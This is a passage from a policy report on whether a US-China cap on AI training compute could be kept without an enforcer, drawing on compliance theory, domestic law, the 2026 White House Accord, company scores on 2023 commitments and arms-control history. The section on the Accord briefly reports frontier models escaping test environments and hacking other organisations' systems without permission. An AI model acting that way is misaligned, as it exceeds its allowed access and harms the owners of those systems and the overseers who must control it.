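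Downs and colleagues also find violations that vague wording and weak capacity cannot explain. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, built under the naval limits agreed in Washington in the early 1920s, was 20% larger than announced. Governments also repeatedly broke trade rules to protect industries that rewarded them politically.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

A high rate of compliance fits both views. It would be more useful to know who breaks a rule, what they gain and what makes them stop.

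| Evidence | Supports Chayes and Chayes | Supports Downs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who fails to report training runs | States with few trained staff | Capable states with something to hide |
| Who exceeds a cap | Developers who misread an unclear rule | Developers who gain most from a larger model |
| What happens when the cap becomes stricter | Breaches stay rare if the wording is clear and help is available | Breaches rise unless penalties rise too |
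| What ends a breach | Explanation, training or more time | Loss of chips, customers or market access |

Both sides cite the control of oil pollution from tankers, one of the clearest successes, as evidence for their view. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to measure and captains often ignored the limits. In 1978 the shipping organisation that made the rules began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. To separate the effect of easier inspection from the effect of detention, one would have to compare ports that inspected and detained ships with ports that only inspected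 them.

Statistical studies face a similar difficulty. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) asks whether states keep an International Monetary Fund commitment because they signed it or because of the conditions that led them to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replies that a treaty can both attract willing states and then hold them to their promise. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reached conflicting results.

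A compute rule that requires only reporting is shallow in most cases, because the developer can still train whatever it wants. Missing reports would therefore probably have the mundane causes that Chayes and Chayes describe. Secret military runs are an exception, since an accurate report would reveal secret information. The depth of a cap depends on what developers had planned. A cap at 10^25 FLOP removes 99% of the planned compute for a company that intended to use 10^27 FLOP, while a cap at 10^27 removes none. A good reporting record would therefore be weak evidence that the same states would keep a strict cap.

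### Turning an international promise into domestic law

If the United States and China signed a training cap, each would need a statute that makes a forbidden training run an offence and gives an agency the power to act, because signing alone would not stop a company in California or Hangzhou. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must likewise make the activities it forbids a crime at home, so national authorities share the work with the international body, as Dunworth explains. An executive order is quicker than a statute but easier to undo, as the fate of Biden's reporting rule showed.

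The statute could also make large data centres hold a licence. Its conditions might require operators to log every large run, admit inspectors and declare new chips. An agency could then penalise an operator for missing logs without proving that a forbidden run took place.

An agency needs engineers to read the logs, or it would have to accept whatever a company told it. Even a diligent agency may fail to convince other countries that its own is complying. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check missile-defence tests against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests reviewed in the same way.

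Courts can enforce the statute against companies, but companies can ask courts to block the agency. Courts also cannot always make a government comply with a treaty. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), a US appeals court held that Congress may denounce treaties and that the other branches cannot prevent it.

Whistleblowers are most valuable when the government itself is cheating, because its own agency is then unlikely to intervene. A large secret run needs engineers, electricians and managers. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 0.2% chance of revealing it in a given month, the chance that at least one does that month is about 9.5%. This is above the 5.3% that was enough to deter cheating in the basic repeated-game example. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the combined chance falls to about 2.5%, which is too low. These numbers are illustrative, but they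 show why legal protection for insiders could matter to a foreign rival.

### What Washington and Beijing can require

American companies can sue, lobby and wait for the next election. In June 2026, Congress was still working on a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a new executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, all from about the same week. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House called in the leading companies to clear up confusion about its rules for advanced models, which it had kept private.

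The states moved first on incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and was due to take effect in January 2027.

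These laws would help a compute treaty only a little. An undisclosed training run above an agreed cap is not in itself a safety incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is about $139 million (69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and an illustrative price of $2 an hour). The reports also go to state authorities, so the planned US-China incident channel would need a reliable way to get them to Washington quickly.

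The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles when it intervenes in companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a private payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Chinese rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But the rules concern harm to networks, data and services, and don't clearly cover a dangerous ability that a developer finds in its own tests. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also exempt research and development not offered to the public, so a training cap would need a new rule there too.

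China could probably impose such a rule faster, but the United States might find it easier to convince outsiders that it was complying. Lawsuits, congressional hearings and a free press expose some American violations even when the government wants them hidden. Chinese courts and newspapers have much less freedom to embarrass the central government, so Washington would have more reason than Beijing to insist on gathering its own evidence.

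### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises rather than new legal duties. Three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission in four cases.

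The Accord describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
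3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

None of the layers limits how much compute a company may use. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The sharpest criticism is of the pact's wording, which says the signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States objects that nobody could prove a company had broken such a commitment. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The critic adds that the pact uses "will" only in a promise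 to meet regularly about standards, and that nothing in it changes the companies' commercial incentives.

The text is a little stronger than this suggests. A later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But it sets no deadline or penalty and requires no evidence. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a public promise could carry some legal weight, but a vague promise is hard to use as proof of deception.

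The Accord's defenders see value in getting fierce competitors to endorse the same controls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The Accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties whose obligations grew in this way. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy, but two years later its members agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 to phase them out. By then they had firmer scientific evidence. The Accord could also lead to stricter obligations if its outside auditors produce findings that lawmakers can use.

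### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on such promises comes from eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

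The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 scored zero. This matters for compute rules because a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

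Five of the Accord's six corporate signatories were among the companies scored:

| Accord signatory | All 2023 commitments | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | Not a signatory | – |

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some commitments were also a poor fit for certain companies, such as those that mostly did not develop models.

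The pattern still gives some support to Downs and colleagues. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. But Wang and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague to judge consistently, which is the problem Chayes and Chayes would expect. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

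The evidence since then is more anecdotal. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the Accord was signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee of the kind the Accord describes might have acted on those warnings. But under the four layers, their findings go to the company's own board, so the public would still depend on voluntary disclosures and leaks to learn whether the company had heeded them.

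## How arms control commitments fared without an enforcer

Arms control offers a much longer record than the companies' White House promises. States have made such commitments to each other for two centuries, almost always with no authority above them to compel compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

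- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, but no binding mechanism follows.
- **None:** the agreement provides for no oversight at all.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

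These figures describe how negotiators designed the agreements, not whether states kept them. They also leave out monitoring outside an agreement, such as satellite photography. The top category is also loose. Wan and colleagues credit the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with helping to build up independent inspection, but the SALT agreements of 1972 had no inspectors.

A companion study, Wan, Miars and colleagues' *Trust but Quantify*, scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scores highest, at 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 19, and the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, scores 14. Agreements on the most dangerous weapons average only 14 points more than the rest. The study attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had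 the means and the motive to demand strict checks from the other. But low scores don't reliably predict violations. No country is known to have broken the Seabed Treaty, probably because countries had little use for weapons there.

### Limits that satellites could check

SALT I produced two agreements in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal anything to evade it.

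Questions went to the Standing Consultative Commission, in which an American and a Soviet commissioner met in private with their advisers. The Commission could not outvote or penalise either government. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of how it handled complaints in its first seven years. Several followed the same course:

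| Complaint | What happened |
|---|---|
| The United States saw what might be extra missile silos under construction (1973) | The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts. Later intelligence agreed, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 |
| An air-defense radar appeared to be tracking long-range missiles in tests (1973–74) | The Soviet Union denied a breach. The activity stopped soon after the complaint |
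| The Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers (1976) | It admitted this before the United States could complain, set a new deadline and met it. Until then, it sent no more submarines with replacement missiles on sea trials |
| The United States put large shelters over its own silos during building work | After Soviet complaints, it shrank them by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

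In each case the Commission gave the accused government a way to explain itself or change course without a public confrontation. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that secrecy had contributed substantially to the Commission's success, but he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

The Commission could not repair a gap in the rules. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than its earlier light missiles, and the State Department conceded that this was not a violation. A compute agreement that left "training run" undefined would invite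 the same kind of dispute.

The State Department had reason to present the record favourably in 1979, because the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, later argued that Carter had settled complaints by accepting what the Soviet Union had already done. That criticism fits the SS-19 better than it fits the launchers, which the Soviet Union did dismantle, though late.

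The Commission also depended on both governments wanting answers. In the Los Angeles Times article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a former American arms control official wrote that it had resolved all 14 of its early cases, eight raised by the United States and six by the Soviet Union. The official complained that the Reagan administration then restricted its own commissioner to making accusations. The Commission's rules had not changed, but the administration no longer saw a use for it, and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had called it a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept.

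### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty's restrictions on radars were meant to give early warning of a breach. A country could build interceptors fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took years. Powell's *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a briefing for President Reagan in July 1988, records that all his experts considered the restrictions essential for this reason.

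An American satellite first detected the radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Analysts thought Soviet planners must have begun work on it at least five years earlier. Satellites of the time could identify an object about a metre across, but cloud and the long northern nights had helped hide the ten-storey building.

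The United States raised concerns about the radar in the Commission and through diplomats, without success. In a January 1984 report, Reagan told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). The Soviet Union continued to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal.

Soviet officials knew that the radar's inward-facing antenna contradicted the treaty, as Katayev (1986), an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), a collection of such documents, also cites a secret CIA report from June 1986. The report concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet warning system, and that its builders had chosen a forbidden site because it was cheaper and near transport links. In public, American officials stressed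 the more alarming possibility that the radar could direct a nationwide missile defence.

In September 1987, a reform-minded Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, brought journalists and members of the US Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The following month the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling would be enough. In November, a memo signed by five senior Soviet officials recommended holding out for American concessions in return.

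The United States had few good ways to retaliate. Powell reported in 1988 that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty and that the government had no military response it wanted to make. Some advisers feared that declaring a "material breach", the legal ground for suspending a treaty, and then doing nothing would look weak. The main way to apply pressure was to refuse new agreements. That August, after a fruitless review of the ABM Treaty, the United States declared that further arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

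The Soviet Union had already offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1988 Nitze and Timbie argued in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that the United States should require the Soviet Union to destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them, but that it might keep the power supply and support buildings. They judged each part by whether keeping it would let the Soviet Union restore the radar sooner than the treaty's drafters had expected. The same test would be useful for a data centre that broke a compute cap, since it could restart quickly if its chips were removed but its power and cooling were left in place.

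Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. He said that removing the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to a strategic arms agreement and strengthen Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He also claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, which Hoffman doubts because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. In May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence that demolition had begun.

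Nearly seven years had passed since the satellite detected the radar. The delay was tolerable because the Soviet Union never finished the radar and so gained no military benefit from the violation. A forbidden training run, however, could be finished in three months. A different Soviet leader also might not have given in. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements more than his predecessors did, so the American refusal to sign new ones put more pressure on him.

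The United States also strained the treaty in 1985, when the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation that would have allowed it to develop and test space-based defences. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) credits the US Senate more than Soviet protests with defeating this interpretation. The senators were defending their own role in making treaties, but this also protected a Soviet interest through American domestic law.

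In the 1990s, the United States and Russia disagreed about missile defences that no longer fitted the categories in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty did not limit defences against short-range missiles, but newer versions of these defences could also threaten long-range missiles. A Pentagon review in 1993 found that testing one such system, THAAD, would break the treaty as the United States then understood it. In January 1995 the United States declared THAAD compliant on its own authority, and the tests began that April. The two countries tried to separate permitted defences from restricted ones by the speed of the interceptor and the target. In 1997 they agreed on rules for slower interceptors but left the hardest questions about faster ones unresolved. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

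### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes founded in 1973–74 that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A weapons plant looked much like a vaccine factory in satellite images, which could not show what was growing in the fermenters.

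American officials rightly suspected that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological programme, but they couldn't prove it. The 1984 report to Congress made that accusation and also accused Moscow of involvement in toxin attacks in Laos and Cambodia. Many scientists later doubted the second accusation because samples of the supposed poison contained bee droppings. Making the two accusations together made both easier to dismiss.

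Firm knowledge of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia has never fully opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors.

This history is discouraging for anyone who counts on whistleblowers. The earlier example of a secret training run assumed that each insider had a 0.2% chance of exposing it in any month. If only 1,000 people understood what Biopreparat was for, which is probably too low, one important defector in about 192 months would imply a monthly chance of roughly 0.0005% per person, almost 400 times lower. Soviet citizens could not easily travel or speak to foreigners, and the programme limited what each employee knew about the rest of the work. A modern technology company would leak more,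 but a secret military project might not.

The threat of retaliation was also weak. President Richard Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969 because he thought such weapons had little military value. The United States was therefore unlikely to start making them again even if it found proof of Soviet cheating, which was hard to get.

To increase openness, members of the convention introduced annual declarations in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. The declarations cover their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Members consider filing a political obligation, but nobody checks the declarations or penalises a state that sends none. For three decades, fewer than half of the members filed one in a typical year, and only a little over half have done so more recently. Even declarations from every member would not have exposed Biopreparat, since the Soviet Union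 filed its own while the programme was running.

In 1991 the members also asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to assess possible verification measures. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

### Restraint by announcement

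By the mid-1980s, arguments over compliance had made some American officials doubt the value of treaties. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, suggested that each superpower could instead decide its own weapons limits in consultation with the other, without signing an agreement. Critics called this "arms control by press release", according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

The United States and the Soviet Union were already doing something similar with SALT II. They signed the treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In 1981 the US government made clear that it would not, but promised not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed", but he observed its main limits until November 1986, when he deliberately exceeded one, citing Soviet violations. The commitment lasted for years without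 legal force, but it was easy to abandon because each government judged the other's behaviour for itself.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92 went much further. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left it unclear for several days who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar measures, and Yeltsin added further cuts in January 1992.

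Both sides removed thousands of warheads from their forces within a few years, whereas the START I treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush and Gorbachev avoided a quarrel over exact equality because each chose his own cuts. Bush's offer was also safe because he could keep American long-range weapons as a deterrent whatever the Soviet Union did.

The initiatives moved quickly, but they required no exchange of data and no inspections, so nobody outside Russia knows how completely it carried out its part. Successive American governments have accused Russia of breaking its promise to eliminate warheads for short-range land missiles. Russia rejects the criticism and points out that its statements were never legally binding.

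The cuts were deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they changed what both armed forces had deployed. But each government also had its own urgent reason to make them. Bush wanted Soviet warheads out of the hands of rebels and breakaway republics, and Moscow wanted to bring them back to Russia. An AI accident that frightened Washington and Beijing equally might give both governments a similar reason to act. Without such a shock, it seems unlikely that either country would give up thousands of its best chips in the hope that the other would follow.

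### Stopping nuclear tests

One informal halt to nuclear testing collapsed, and another has lasted for decades. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a long series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had prepared while the others held back, so the United States began its next series at a disadvantage.

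Gorbachev tried again in 1985 by unilaterally halting Soviet nuclear tests. Reagan refused to join, saying that the United States could not verify the halt. To show that monitoring was possible, Velikhov brought an American environmental group to the main Soviet test site in July 1986 to set up seismic instruments. The Soviet military insisted that the group switch the instruments off if testing resumed, which it did the following February.

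The present restraint on nuclear testing dates from the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Congress imposed the first US pause by law. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was supposed to make the halt permanent, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Only 35 have done so, not counting Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

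India and Pakistan last tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Since then, only North Korea has announced nuclear explosions, the most recent in 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its preparatory organisation runs hundreds of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean tests. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

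The established nuclear powers also have less to gain from tests than they once did, because they have data from hundreds of past explosions and can study their warheads with computers and laboratory experiments. The United States had carried out more tests than any other country, so a halt preserved its lead in knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, may get a more capable model from a larger training run.

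The halt is under strain. In autumn 2025, President Trump ordered a return to testing. American officials have also accused China of resuming tests, and officials from both countries met quietly this year to discuss the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Seismometers can miss very small explosions, so such an accusation is hard to confirm or refute from outside the country.

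Another problem was measuring compliance with a numerical limit on tests. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbade underground explosions above 150 kilotons. Since neither side could predict a bomb's yield exactly, they agreed that one or two slight accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The United States had to estimate Soviet yields from the size of distant tremors, and in 1984 it reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit several times. But American analysts had calibrated their method on tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than it does at the main Soviet site, so they had overestimated the Soviet yields. Once they corrected for this, the Soviet tests appeared consistent with the limit.

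Estimates of a training run's compute would also depend on assumptions, especially about utilisation. If inspectors knew that a cluster ran for 90 days and assumed 40% utilisation, they might estimate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If utilisation was actually 30%, the run used only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below a limit of 10^25. The parties would need to agree in advance on a margin of error, as the superpowers did for accidental breaches of the test limit.

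### New START after the inspections stopped

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had some of the strongest verification in the Uppsala study. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Inspectors visited missile, submarine and bomber bases. Over the treaty's lifetime, the two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026).

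The parties to New START agreed to count each heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, although it could carry many. Independent estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side therefore do not prove that either exceeded the limit of 1,550. Despite the agreed rules, Russia objected when the United States excluded submarine launchers and bombers from its total after converting them. *The New START Treaty* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists 56 such launchers and 41 such bombers.

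Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) gives the official Russian explanation that Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine hindered Russian inspectors' flights, visas and payments, and gave the United States an unfair advantage. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped the required exchange of data. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

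Both governments said that they would still respect the numerical limits. Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers fairly easily, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty's most important number became uncertain. The State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but said it lacked the information to be sure.

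The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year. Trump refused to extend the treaty, calling it badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and asked for a new one. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that the central limits had expired and that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

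That week, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two talked. Neither government published such a commitment. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

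Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no limits or timetable. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Russia has offered temporary restraint, and the United States has declined to promise any. The two countries no longer exchange data, so official figures no longer show whether either has stayed below 1,550 warheads.

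Replacing New START is difficult partly because Washington wants to include China. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and has traditionally demanded that they make deep cuts before it negotiates. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat that demand before the summit. The limits that the United States accepted in 2010 look worse to it now that China's arsenal is growing. Parties outside a compute cap would make the cap less attractive to its members in the same way.

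### Three inspections or seven

Washington and Moscow came close to a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Both accepted that seismometers would sometimes fail to distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and that inspectors might have to visit the site. They disagreed about how many visits to allow. The United States had once asked for 20 a year but came down to seven. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that the inspectors would be spies. He offered two or three visits and complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept even these.

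An example shows what the difference might have been worth. Suppose seismometers record 70 ambiguous tremors a year, six of them secret tests, and inspectors visit some at random. Assume also that they always recognise a test site when they reach it. The chance of catching at least one test is one minus the chance that every visit goes to a real earthquake:

Three visits: 1 − (64/70 × 63/69 × 62/68) ≈ 24%

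Seven visits: 1 − (64/70 × 63/69 × … × 58/64) ≈ 48%

These chances correspond to about 2.3% and 5.3% a month. In the repeated game described earlier, three visits would not deter a state that weighted next month at 0.95, but seven just would. Three would be enough to deter a more patient state with a weight of 0.99, while even seven would not deter one with a weight of 0.90. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

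Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained, but Kennedy had to judge how much risk of a secret test was acceptable, and Khrushchev how much risk of espionage. Those judgments also depended on domestic politics, since Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and many senators thought seven visits were too few.

In August 1963 the two countries and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspectors. Because the two superpowers had insisted on greater certainty, the treaty did not cover underground tests, the ones they disagreed about. They went on to carry out more than a thousand further explosions underground. A compute agreement could fail in the same way if one government refused to accept any chance of a hidden training run and the other refused the inspections needed to reduce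 that chance.

### The cases compared

In the table, "reciprocal" means that each side's restraint depended on the other's.

| Commitment | Could rivals observe compliance? | Reciprocal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | The three original parties stopped atmospheric tests and continued underground |
| SALT I launcher limits, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Both sides largely kept them and settled most disputes privately |
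| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Large radars yes, but sometimes late | Yes | The Soviet Union reversed one serious breach; the United States later withdrew |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed 1974 | Yes, with a margin of error | Yes | Soviet tests were probably within the limit, despite American accusations |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Hardly | Weakly | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
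| SALT II, signed 1979, never ratified | Partly | Yes | Both sides broadly observed it until the United States stopped in 1986 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Partly | Yes | Rapid, deep withdrawals; Russia's full compliance is unconfirmed |
| Halt to nuclear tests, since the 1990s | Yes, except very small explosions | Yes | The five established nuclear powers have announced no tests since 1996 |
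| New START, 2011–2026 | Launchers yes, warheads only with inspections | Yes | Limits apparently held, with growing doubt about warheads, then expired |

Commitments held up better when rivals could detect a breach and respond by dropping their own restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither advantage, so it can't be used to tell which mattered more. Nine well-known cases are also far too few for statistical analysis, and most involve the same two countries.

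The selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe applies here too, because states prefer to regulate what is easy to regulate. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count silos. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Both superpowers then added thousands of warheads to their arsenals while keeping the agreement, by fitting several to each missile. Developers could similarly comply with a cap on the number of AI chips while training more powerful models on the chips they were allowed.

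## Counting chips and finding data centres from outside

Like SALT I, a compute agreement without inspectors would have to limit things that a rival can observe from outside. A rival can look for data centres from space, measure their heat, compare the number of chips made with the number that have a known owner, and listen to insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could find most data centres of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts, or MW), but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect.

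### Buildings and cooling plant

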